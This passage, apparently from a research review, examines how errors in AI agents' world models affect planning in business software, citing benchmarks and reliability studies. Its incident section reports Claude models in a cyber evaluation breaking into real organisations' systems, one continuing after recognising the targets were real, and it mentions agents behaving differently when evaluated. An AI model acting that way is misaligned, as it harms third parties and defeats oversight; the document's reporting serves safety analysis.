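Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time and the simulator 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. But both may lack the same rule, for example that the supplier's fraud review delays the third order in a week. If 10 of every 100 decisions involve a third order, both get those 10 wrong, and the agent makes 10 other mistakes that the simulator avoids.

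| Out of 100 decisions | Independent errors | Same missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the simulator right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the agent right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Right if the agent always follows the simulator | 90 | 90 |
| Right if the agent asks the supplier whenever the two disagree | 98 | 90 |

An agent that always follows the simulator is exactly as accurate as the simulator, so its result is the same in both columns. Agreement between the agent and the simulator is misleading when they share a flaw, as it is for several delivery models trained on the same outdated records. When their errors are independent, they agree 74 times and are right in 97% of those cases, but when both lack the missing rule, they agree 90 times and are right in 89%. An agent that asks the supplier only about disagreements will never ask about the fraud review.

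A less accurate simulator can therefore be more useful. Suppose the simulator is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the agent's. Following it blindly lowers the agent's accuracy from 80% to 70%. But if the agent asks the supplier whenever it and the simulator disagree, it gets 94 out of 100 decisions right, more than with the 90% simulator that lacks the same rule as the agent. It has to ask 38 times, so this only makes sense where asking takes little time or money.

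A simulator can therefore help only if it is sometimes right when the agent is wrong. The agent must also be able to tell when to distrust the simulator, unless the simulator is right in most of their disagreements. The share of decisions that involve a missing rule is not fixed either. Search favours options that the model overrates, so a planner that searches harder may find that frequent small orders look cheap. If third orders rise from 10 decisions in 100 to 30, at most 70 of the 100 can be right.

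### A simulator that learns from experience

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, a simulator that uses the same language model as the agent. On its own, such a simulator would probably share many of the agent's errors, so WorldEvolver adds a record of what actually happened after earlier actions.

The agent first drafts an action. The system retrieves the past cases with the most similar actions, usually five, and the simulator uses them to predict the result. The agent sees the prediction only if the simulator is confident enough. It then makes its final choice. The system learns from the real result without changing the language model's weights. It stores the result, and if the prediction was wrong, the language model writes a general rule to explain the mistake. Later results raise or lower that rule's score,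 and the simulator stops using the rule if its score falls to zero.

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens of its prediction:

q = exp( (1/n) · Σ log pᵢ )

The thresholds were very high, often around 0.9999 or above.

The extra record made predictions much more accurate. In ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, the share of Gemma-4-26B's predictions that exactly matched the next observation rose from 4% without the record to 53% with it. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments, exact matches rose from 0.4% to 52%.

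Decisions improved far less. The next table gives the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of five attempts, out of 134 tasks in ALFWorld and 90 in ScienceWorld. A ReAct agent alternates between thinking and acting, and a ReflAct agent also reflects on its goal before each action.

| Agent and environment | No simulator | Every prediction shown | Only confident predictions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
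| Gemma, ReAct, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma, ReflAct, ALFWorld | 26.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| Gemma, ReAct, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemma, ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 42.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct, ALFWorld | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

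Showing every prediction lowered success by half a point on average, while showing only the confident ones raised it by 2.4 points. The filtered version beat the unfiltered one in all eight rows, which is the best evidence here for consulting the world model selectively.

The evidence that agents do better with the simulator than without it is weaker. In every row, the 95% confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap. With 90 tasks, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in each direction, and the largest gain was 8 points. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real benefit, particularly when both conditions use the same tasks. But GPT-5.4-mini did worse with the filtered simulator in two of its four rows. The results also look better with five attempts than with one. On Gemma's first attempts, the filtered simulator helped in ScienceWorld but not in ALFWorld.

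Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini gained less because it already predicts the effects of its actions well. A stronger agent also has less to gain from a simulator's advice. If an agent improves from being right 80% of the time to 95%, but still always follows a simulator that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy will be 5 points lower than if it decided alone. A stronger agent therefore needs either a better simulator or better judgement about when to ignore it.

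Another test shows that prediction accuracy and task success can be only loosely connected. When the researchers erased the simulator's memory before each new sequence of actions in ScienceWorld, the share of Gemma's predictions that were exactly right fell from 52% to 21%. Erasing it before each new task lowered success by only about one point, though the simulator could still learn across the five attempts at a task. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes what the agent does and the agent can't recover after seeing the real result. Even confident predictions changed Gemma's draft action on only 5–17% of the steps where it saw one.

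In the shop, the record would eventually contain a nine-day delivery caused by the fraud review. But WorldEvolver searches for similar actions by comparing their words, and "order 100 units" is worded the same whether it is the first order of the week or the third. The search would return mostly five-day deliveries, and the simulator could confidently predict five days again.

### More accurate predictions, same results

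Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, used a different kind of model for the simulator than for the agent. The simulator is a neural network with fewer than 100,000 parameters, trained on the true results of actions in planning problems. Each problem consists of linked items, such as subtasks, that can be pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The network predicts what each available action would change, how likely it is to fail and how useful it would be. The language model reads these predictions, picks an action and states which items it expects to change. If its expectation differs too much from the network's, the system shows it the discrepancy and prompts it to revise its prediction or its action.

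In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, adding the network reduced the share of items whose status the agent predicted wrongly from 17.6% to 3.5%. The agent completed every task with or without the network. The network increased token use by about 20%.

The test could not have shown a higher success rate, because the agent was already at 100%. The result also shows that the wrong predictions were harmless in these tasks. The agent saw the true state after every step, so it could discard a false expectation before choosing the next action. A separate live test, in which the agent followed links between facts, shows this more clearly. Without the network, GPT-4o-mini predicted 89% of statuses wrongly and still succeeded 83% of the time. With the network, it predicted 80% wrongly and succeeded 87% of the time, but used 75% more tokens.

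Accurate predictions along the way are worth pursuing when a manager relies on the forecast, when the agent takes several actions before it can observe anything, or when one of its actions can't be undone. A shop agent that checks the shelf before every order loses little from a wrong stock prediction, but one that commits to a month of orders could lose a great deal. For amplification, better predictions can shrink the overestimate even when real performance stays the same.

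Song and Cai also estimate that, over ten steps, an agent that replans by itself has a 97.8% chance of making at least one false prediction or invalid action, compared with 75.3% for an agent with the network. Both figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, but Song and Cai are concerned that one false belief leads to others, which would make errors cluster. With the network, the agent makes an average of 1.3 errors in ten steps. If all of those errors fell in runs where every step was wrong, only 13% of runs would contain an error, instead of 75%. Song and Cai accept that errors may be dependent and offer the figures as a reference point rather than a bound.

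The error rates in that calculation come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini. The researchers calibrated the program on only five live episodes, and it also produced their main result, a rise in success from 67% to 84%. In a different table, GPT-4o-mini's success rate is 75.5% alone and 79.5% with the network, and its results on one type of problem are labeled as live. That is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in the live test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

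Their proof that checking reduces false predictions has a simple form. If p is the chance of a false prediction before the check, α the chance that the check detects it and β the chance that the agent then corrects it, the chance afterwards is

p(1 − αβ)

The live reduction from 17.6% to 3.5% corresponds to αβ = 0.8. The proof assumes that a check never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so it leaves out the cases where only the agent is right. Those cases made up 8 of every 100 decisions in the example with independent errors. The check also detects an error only when the network and the agent disagree. If the network's training data contained no third orders, the network would miss the fraud review as the agent does, and α would be zero for those deliveries.

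## How do agents fare in business software with hidden side effects?

The fraud review that delays a third order in a week is a *hidden workflow*, an automatic rule in business software that changes records after an action without notifying the agent. Business software can contain thousands of automatic rules. When someone hands over a laptop or closes a support request, these rules may update other tables, change permissions or trigger more rules. An agent that works through tools may see only the reply to its own action, such as "success".

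*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem in a developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to track staff accounts, equipment, support requests and expenses. The copy has more than 4,000 business rules, which make immediate changes such as setting one field based on another, and 55 active workflows, which can span many steps and several tables. Agents create, read, update and delete records with 108 tools.

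### How one assignment breaks a rule about the next

The paper's main example involves equipment and security clearance. Suppose User X has clearance level 3 (the levels here are invented) and already holds three items. An agent has to give X two more, D and E, which both require level 3. The agent knows that company policy forbids giving anyone an item that requires a higher clearance than they have.

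The agent sees that the levels match and assigns D. X now has four items, and a workflow lowers clearance by one level for anyone with more than three items. This triggers a second workflow that takes back every item that requires more than level 2, including D. The agent then assigns E, which breaks the policy because X is no longer at level 3. Both assignments return a success message.

Each decision is sensible given what the agent believes. Its world model lacks both workflows, so it expects the clearance to stay at 3. But it could have avoided the violation by rereading X's record before assigning E.

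### Agents with and without a log of changes

Fifty of the benchmark's 234 tasks require an agent to carry out work like this, with about 13 actions per task. Each agent attempted them under two conditions, one with only the ordinary tool replies and one that added a log of the database changes after each action, with the old and new values. The log includes changes made by hidden workflows, but not the rules behind them.

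An agent can reach its goal and break a policy on the way, so Gupta and colleagues also measure *constrained success*, the share of tasks completed without breaking any stated rule. For N tasks, it is

(1/N) · Σ G(u) · (1 − V(u))

where G(u) is 1 if the agent reached the goal of task u, or correctly reported that the task was impossible, and V(u) is 1 if it broke a rule. Both are otherwise 0.

| Model | Goal reached, replies only | Constrained success, replies only | Goal reached, with log | Constrained success, with log | Cost per task, without and with log |
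|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% | $0.14, $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% | $0.41, $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% | $1.79, $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% | $3.08, $5.00 |

Together, the four models reached the goal in 59 of 200 attempts without the log, but followed the rules in only 10 of those. With the log, they reached it 84 times and followed the rules in 37. The number of successes that broke a rule barely changed, from 49 to 47, so nearly all the improvement came from successes that followed the rules.

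Although the log made each task more expensive, it lowered the cost of completing a task within the rules. If the costs in the table are averages per attempt, Sonnet 4.5 cost about $45 per constrained success without the log and $12 with it. But companies can't always provide such a log. Gupta and colleagues point out that detailed logs can be slow and costly, and that reading them often requires special access.

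Opus 4.5 cost more than Sonnet 4.5 but had fewer than half as many constrained successes when both had access to the log. Without the log, Opus had four and Sonnet had two. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the 50 tasks are five variations on each of ten templates, and Sonnet's eight-task lead with the log could come from two templates. Both models also sometimes misused tools or wrote output that the software could not read.

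Most tasks still failed when agents had the log. One reason is that the log shows the drop in clearance only after the agent has assigned D, when it can still hold back E but can no longer protect D. Agents also lost track of people and items that changed several times, and generally didn't try to undo violations. Some tasks were impossible under the rules. Agents had instructions to report such tasks, but no model recognised any of them.

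The failures without the log weren't entirely due to missing information either, because the agents had tools for reading records. They averaged 11 to 13 steps, fewer than the reference solutions, so they apparently did little extra checking. However, the instructions told them to follow the task's sequence of actions closely, which may have discouraged checking.

In another 50 tasks, models reviewed a finished record of actions and had to name the broken rule and the action that broke it. Accuracy was 4–6% with tool replies alone and 24–42% with the log. The low scores without the log are a poor measure of the models' reasoning, because the replies often did not contain the answer. With the log, models were much better at finding a single violation than several. Records with several violations were also twice as long, at 109,000 tokens on average, so length may explain part of the difference.

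### Predicting what the database will do

The remaining 134 tasks test prediction without a goal. In half of them, a model reads a sequence of one to five actions and predicts all the resulting database changes. Gupta and colleagues score the overlap between the prediction and the real log by dividing the number of changes that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If ten changes occur and the model predicts five, four of them correctly, the overlap is 4/11, or 36%.

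GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. Their scores fell from 22–32% for one action to 13–15% for five. But the share of predictions that were exactly right, which averaged 5–9%, rose from 0% for one action to 10–19% for four, so it isn't clear that errors simply accumulate with each action. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first prediction is hard because the model has not yet been shown the state of the database.

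These scores understate how well the models predict the changes that matter in practical work. One example log lists 88 changes in four tables, many of them to the software's own performance statistics. A model could miss nearly all of these and still predict that an assignment lowers someone's clearance. A prediction of "0" where the database records "False" also counts as wrong. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average overlap, yet Sonnet had almost twice Gemini's constrained success with the log. A more useful test would score only the changes that affect the agent's goal or a policy.

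In the other half, models worked backwards from the database changes to the actions that caused them. They named the right tool about 80% of the time but got the whole action right only 18–28% of the time. Many of the errors involved identifiers. About three-quarters of the wrong user identifiers were usernames instead of the internal codes the software required, which is a mistake about the format of a record rather than the rules that change it.

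### Damage from a missing rule is not yet amplification

The comparison with and without the log shows that agents do worse when they can't see how the software responds. Because each model ran at only one setting, we can't tell from this comparison whether stronger reasoning makes the problem worse.

The design also made amplification unlikely to appear, because each task dictated the order of the actions and agents couldn't choose their own approach. Suppose an agent with more freedom has to distribute six laptops to a team. A careful planner might assign all six to the team leader, because one delivery is cheaper than six, and so trigger the workflow that lowers clearance. A less thorough agent might assign each laptop to the person who needs it and never trigger the workflow. The better planner would then do more harm, although neither agent knew about the workflow.

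The results also do not show how often hidden workflows cause violations in ordinary work, because specialists looked for harmful chains of rules and designed the tasks to trigger them. The benchmark covers ten policies in one system. Gupta and colleagues believe the lessons will carry over to other systems, but this remains untested.

All eight authors work at Skyfall AI, and two, Kaheer Suleman and Sumit Pasupalak, co-founded it. According to *Skyfall AI*, a page by its investor M13, the company focuses on world models and simulators for businesses. Another investor's post, NextView's *Beyond the Next Word*, describes a product that would simulate the consequences of business decisions. The paper's call for agents that learn how a system behaves therefore supports what the company is building. Skyfall has released the benchmark, so others can check the measurements. But the paper never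 tests an agent with a learned world model or a simulator, so its claim that reliability requires one goes beyond the evidence.

### Plans written by people

Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *EnterpriseOps-Gym* about what limits business agents. Their team at ServiceNow and two research partners built a simulated company with 164 database tables and 512 tools, and wrote 1,150 tasks in areas such as email, customer service and human resources. A task counts as complete only if the final database passes every check, including checks for broken rules and side effects. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 37.4%, the highest score of the 14 models tested.

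An experiment tested why agents failed by separating planning from execution in the three hardest single areas. Agents carried out the work with no plan, a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a plan by a person. Each table cell gives an agent's success rates under these three conditions, in that order.

| Agent | Customer service | IT service | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7, 27.4, 55.7 | 17.6, 22.2, 33.3 | 21.6, 30.4, 56.5 |
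| Kimi K2 | 7.1, 19.6, 42.2 | 12.2, 18.1, 29.1 | 8.2, 17.2, 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.4, 15.2, 33.9 | 6.7, 11.7, 20.9 | 7.6, 17.9, 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8, 16.8, 37.2 | 5.6, 12.2, 23.3 | 7.1, 19.6, 36.4 |

Human plans raised success rates by 14 to 35 percentage points for the three weaker models and by 16 to 39 for Sonnet 4.5. With these plans, the small Qwen3-4B did about as well as Opus 4.5 without them. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that even small models can execute a good plan. The second claim is too strong, because Sonnet 4.5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Qwen3-4B with the same human plans, and even Sonnet failed two-thirds of the IT tasks.

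### Do the plans also contain knowledge of the system?

The people who wrote the plans also carried out each task in the simulated company and recorded every action, its result and the reason for it. Their plans can therefore include facts that an agent would otherwise have to discover.

In one IT task, an employee had fixed a remote connection problem, recorded as incident INC0000004, and asked the agent to draft a help article and link it to the incident. Two companies in the database used that incident number. The search returned the wrong company's incident, which was still open, concerned a different fault and was assigned to someone else. Sonnet 4.5 linked the article to it anyway. If a human plan says to pick the resolved incident assigned to this employee, it gives the agent the solution to the main difficulty as well as the order of the steps.

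Malay and colleagues don't measure how much of the improvement comes from such facts. Hugging Face's listing for the main *EnterpriseOps-Gym* task set has no data field for the plans, so outsiders can't use that set to check. A better experiment would give one group of agents the relevant facts without a plan, another group the order of the steps without the facts, and a third group both.

Sonnet 4.5's results with its own plans are cleaner evidence. Its success rose by 5 to 11 points when it wrote a plan first, even though no person added information, so better planning helps somewhat without new knowledge. Human plans added another 11 to 28 points, which could come from better planning, knowledge of the database or both.

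Sonnet 4.5 did worse in all three areas when it split its plan into subtasks for separate agents than when it carried out the whole plan itself. In customer service and human resources, it did worse with the split plan than with no plan at all. Malay and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which each step depends on the state left by earlier steps.

The two benchmarks also place different demands on an agent. Reviewers checked that each EnterpriseOps-Gym task required no outside knowledge of the field, and in the policy-heavy examples the instructions state the rules. In one customer-service task, the instructions require an agent to mark a case as pending after linking an article to it. A Claude Sonnet agent failed because it missed this step, though it completed everything else. In World of Workflows, an automatic rule might make such a change, and the agent would have to discover it.

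Each study mainly finds the weakness that its tasks expose. An agent that forgets a rule in its instructions needs to plan or check its work more carefully, but one that has never seen the rule needs evidence about the system, which a longer plan can't supply. Testing agents with and without the hidden rules, while also varying the quality of their planning, would show how much each factor contributes, but neither paper does this.

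Real systems can also mislead agents through the data they return. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated company where records conflict and a search may return only part of a list without any warning. An agent that assumes the list is complete will be wrong about the current situation even if it knows every rule. The paper reports consequences such as incorrect refunds and exposed customer data, but it doesn't distinguish errors caused by missing information from those caused by weak planning.

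### More thinking on the same tasks

In one experiment, Malay and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B with three thinking budgets. This comes closer to testing amplification because it varies reasoning within a single model.

| Area | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team workspaces | 4.0% | 25.0% | 32.0% |
| Customer service | 1.1% | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| Email | 25.0% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| IT service | 1.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
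| Calendar | 8.7% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| Human resources | 0.0% | 9.2% | 16.3% |
| File storage | 8.6% | 29.5% | 41.0% |

More thinking helped in every area up to the medium budget and in five of the seven areas beyond it. The small drop in email amounts to about three tasks and could be chance. A task fails if the agent breaks a rule, so the model wasn't completing more tasks at the expense of policy. In this setting, stronger reasoning improved the model's performance despite any errors in its understanding of the software.

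The result doesn't rule out amplification where important rules are hidden. The experimenters also didn't record what the agent expected to happen, so they couldn't have detected a growing overestimate. In IT service, the plateau at 6% suggests that something other than thinking time limited the model. Malay and colleagues suspect gaps in its knowledge or its understanding of policy.

More thinking had less consistent effects on whether agents declined impossible tasks. The benchmark includes 30 of these, which an agent should decline without changing anything. GPT-5.2 did much better on ordinary tasks at high effort than at low effort, but the share of impossible tasks it handled correctly fell from 53.9% to 50.0%, a difference of about one task. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 40.0% to 53.8% on impossible tasks when its effort rose from medium to high. No model handled more than 53.9% of them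 correctly.

Success fell on longer tasks, but by less than accumulated errors alone would predict. The closed models' average success rate was about 35% on four-step tasks and just under 20% on sixteen-step tasks. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, a 35% success rate after four steps would fall to 1.5% after sixteen. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from features of particular tasks, such as a misleading record or an easily forgotten rule, rather than from the number of steps.

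### Results from newer models

Later models do better on EnterpriseOps-Gym but still fail about half of the tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent version of the test, reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 51%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 50% and GPT-5.5 47%. These scores aren't exactly comparable with Opus 4.5's earlier 37.4%, because Artificial Analysis used its own harness and 1,117 tasks. Human resources and IT service were still the hardest areas, with completion rates of 26% and 28%.

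The best score has barely changed since then. On the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 still leads with 51.1%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, listed at low and medium effort, is outside the top three at both settings. These scores don't show how well the newer models cope with hidden workflows, because reviewers had already checked that the task requirements were complete.

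Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks in the July run. If every task had the benchmark's average of 5.3 checks and errors were independent, it would have completed about 29% of tasks. It completed 51%, which suggests that its failed checks were clustered in the same tasks. An early misunderstanding, such as picking the wrong incident, could produce this pattern by causing errors in several later steps.

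Taking more turns didn't reliably prevent such failures. In July, Claude Fable 5 averaged 6.5 turns per task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached nearly the same score with 13.5. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini tended to make more attempts before giving up. Grok 4.5 averaged 17.4 turns, but sometimes called the same tools repeatedly without making progress.

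## What follows for organisations that deploy more capable agents?

A company whose agent makes fewer mistakes has good reason to give it more work, larger budgets and wider access to its systems. The company's losses can then grow even though the agent has improved, as in this invented example.

| | Actions a day | Share wrong | Cost of an error | Loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 100 | 4% | €50 | €200 |
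| Better agent, same job | 100 | 2% | €50 | €100 |
| Better agent, larger job | 500 | 2% | €100 | €1,000 |

The better agent would halve the loss in the old job. In the new job, it takes five times as many actions and each error costs twice as much, so the company loses five times what it lost before. To keep the loss at €200, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

The growth comes from *exposure*, meaning how many actions an agent takes and how much each can cost. It isn't amplification, because the weaker agent would lose even more in the larger job, €2,000 a day. A company can reduce exposure by capping the number or value of actions. To reduce amplification, it needs to give the agent the correct delivery time, keep some spare stock or shorten the plan. A cap also limits the damage from amplification, but the agent will keep making plans that depend on the error.

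A company can tell the two apart by running the same model at low and high reasoning effort, on the same tasks and with the same permissions. Even with the same permissions, one agent may risk more than another on a single assumption. A planner that places a month of orders in one morning, for example, loses more if it has the delivery time wrong than an agent that orders one batch. The company should also record how much each agent commits before checking the results.

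A larger loss may still be worth accepting. If every correct action earns €5, the weaker agent makes €280 a day after the cost of its errors, and the better agent in the larger job makes €1,450. But an average can hide rare, expensive errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, describes most failures of AI agents as benign and a few as catastrophic. An average cost of €100 per error could mean that 999 errors in 1,000 cost nothing and the other costs €100,000. At ten errors a day, the company should expect one of these expensive errors about every 100 days, and a 30-day trial would have a 74% chance of including none.

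### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

An average success rate does not show how an agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve measures for agents.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
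| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faults in tools, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

A well-calibrated agent succeeds at, for example, 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reports more confidence in a success than in a failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

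The two safety measures combine into a formula:

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the worst violation in those tasks

The risk score corresponds to the error rate times the severity of an error, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. The score applies to a single task, so an agent that takes on five times as many tasks can do five times the harm with the same score.

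Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and working with files, and handled 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench, another benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

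Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. In Princeton's *Benchmark*, a table of the GAIA results, accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 79.2%, while overall reliability, which leaves out safety, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.85 on a scale up to 1. The most accurate agent failed 76% less often than the least accurate one, but its shortfall from perfect reliability was only 48% smaller.

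The most accurate agent had the lowest discrimination score of the 15, at 0.57, so a company can't depend on such an agent to point out which of its answers are wrong. Calibration and compliance with rules improved in recent models, but consistency improved little, and agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

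Models trained to reason were generally more reliable than other models, though they led by less in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench. Most of these comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but there is no sign in them that reasoning makes agents less reliable overall.

The apparent gap between accuracy and reliability depends on which measures go into the score, and the study used one harness for each benchmark. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. In *New Paper*, a summary of the study's first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers expect slower progress, because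 going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Unpredictable failures might also stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, but the researchers think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for that.

An agent can be reliable and still have a wrong world model. For example, it might expect two-day deliveries in every run, even after a supplier has moved its warehouse and deliveries take longer. The tests of changed environments rename fields and reformat dates but keep the meaning the same, so they don't measure how an agent handles this kind of change.

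### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case in which capable agents were wrong about their situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into the systems of fictional companies. The models' instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the environment.

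Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, a model came across real systems, mistook them for part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access. The runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access.

The models differed in how they handled evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four runs but continued anyway. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic explains the other two the same way, but its description of those runs doesn't include such reasoning, so the evidence for a false belief is weaker there.

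Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which may have seemed wrong because its training data came from earlier years. It never reconsidered, and its actions affected 15 real systems. The newest of the three, an internal research model, also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it worked out that its target had no connection with the exercise.

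Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and the account is the company's own, so we can't tell from it whether stronger reasoning makes such mistakes more or less likely. Mythos 5 noticed that its instructions conflicted with its surroundings, which is necessary for correcting a wrong assumption, but then used its reasoning to defend that assumption. The internal model used its reasoning to drop the same assumption, though only after it had gained access to a real system.

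The false belief came from the people who set up the tests. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A company could make a similar mistake by telling an agent it's working in a copy of the payment system when that copy still sends real payments. Blocking payments from the copy would protect the company whatever the agent believes.

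### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume when planning that agents may behave unexpectedly. It is mainly about security and reports no tests of its recommendations, but many of them would also limit the harm from a wrong world model.

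In the World of Workflows experiment, showing agents a log of the database changes their actions caused helped them finish more tasks within the rules. If a company's software can't supply such a log, the agent could reread the important records after each change, but the experiment didn't test this.

Researchers have also tested systems that check an agent's predictions. These systems improved the predictions far more than the decisions. A manager could have the agent write down each forecast before it acts, then compare it with the result to see whether forecasts are growing too optimistic, but so far this is only a proposal. In an invented example by Rabanser and colleagues, a software team lets an agent block code changes whenever it is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. A month later, the team discovers that warnings with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time. With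 100 such warnings, chance would move that figure by about 5 points, so the team could be sure that the agent was overconfident.

Some indirect evidence supports trial runs in a copy of the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the sandbox. Neither source tests whether this prevents harm later. World of Workflows ran in a developer copy of ServiceNow and exposed many harmful side effects, which suggests that such copies can reveal them. But a company's copy contains only the company's own rules. It would lack the supplier's fraud review, so an agent could place three orders a week in the copy for months without seeing a delay. The agencies also warn that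 agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

Another proposal is for the agent to take small, reversible test actions in the real system. It could assign one laptop and reread the employee's record before assigning the rest. This would expose a rule that applies to every assignment, but not one that starts at a threshold, such as the workflow that lowers an employee's clearance after a fourth item. Some actions are also harder to reverse than they seem. For example, taking back the fourth item may not restore the employee's clearance.

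The guidance recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. The low discrimination scores support this, since an agent that can't recognise its own failures won't know when to ask. The guidance reports no test of the recommendation, but a calculation shows why selective review makes sense. Suppose that 50 of the better agent's 500 daily actions are irreversible, and that an error costs €550 in one of these and €50 in any other action. The daily loss is still €1,000. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, checking the 50 irreversible actions saves €440 a day, or €8.80 per review. Checking the other 450 saves only €360, or €0.80 per review.

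Reviewers catch errors only if they know something the agent doesn't. A procedure written for ideal conditions could mislead them as easily as it could the agent. A manager who sees the request "assign item D to User X" and knows only the company's written policy would approve it, because the clearance levels match. To catch the error, the manager would need a forecast of the changes the assignment will trigger, or help from someone who knows the workflows.

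The last measure is to widen an agent's authority only as its results in that organisation justify it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. Rabanser and colleagues also advise companies to build their own evaluations, because general benchmarks don't contain a company's own data and rules. Neither source reports an experiment comparing its advice with other ways to deploy agents.

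A company can estimate how much evidence each phase needs. If an agent makes no errors in n independent actions, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below the 0.4% needed in the larger job, the agent would have to complete about 750 actions without an error, which takes eight days at 100 actions a day. But the €100,000 error in the earlier example happens only once in 50,000 actions, so 750 error-free actions are almost no evidence that the agent won't make it. A limit on the value of each action would protect the company better than a longer trial.

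Good results under narrow authority may also not carry over to wider authority. An agent with a budget for two orders a week will never trigger the fraud review, so its record will look perfect until the company raises the budget. It's therefore safer to widen one limit at a time and watch the results again after each change. Past results also become weaker evidence when the developer replaces the model or someone changes the software's rules.

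### When caution costs more than it saves

Every limit on an agent also reduces the evidence it can learn from. Suppose a strong agent with wide authority makes four errors a day and learns a system's rules in three days, while a more restricted agent makes one error a day but needs 20 days. The first makes 12 errors while it learns and the second makes 20, so if errors do little harm and are easy to undo, the restrictions cause more harm than they prevent.

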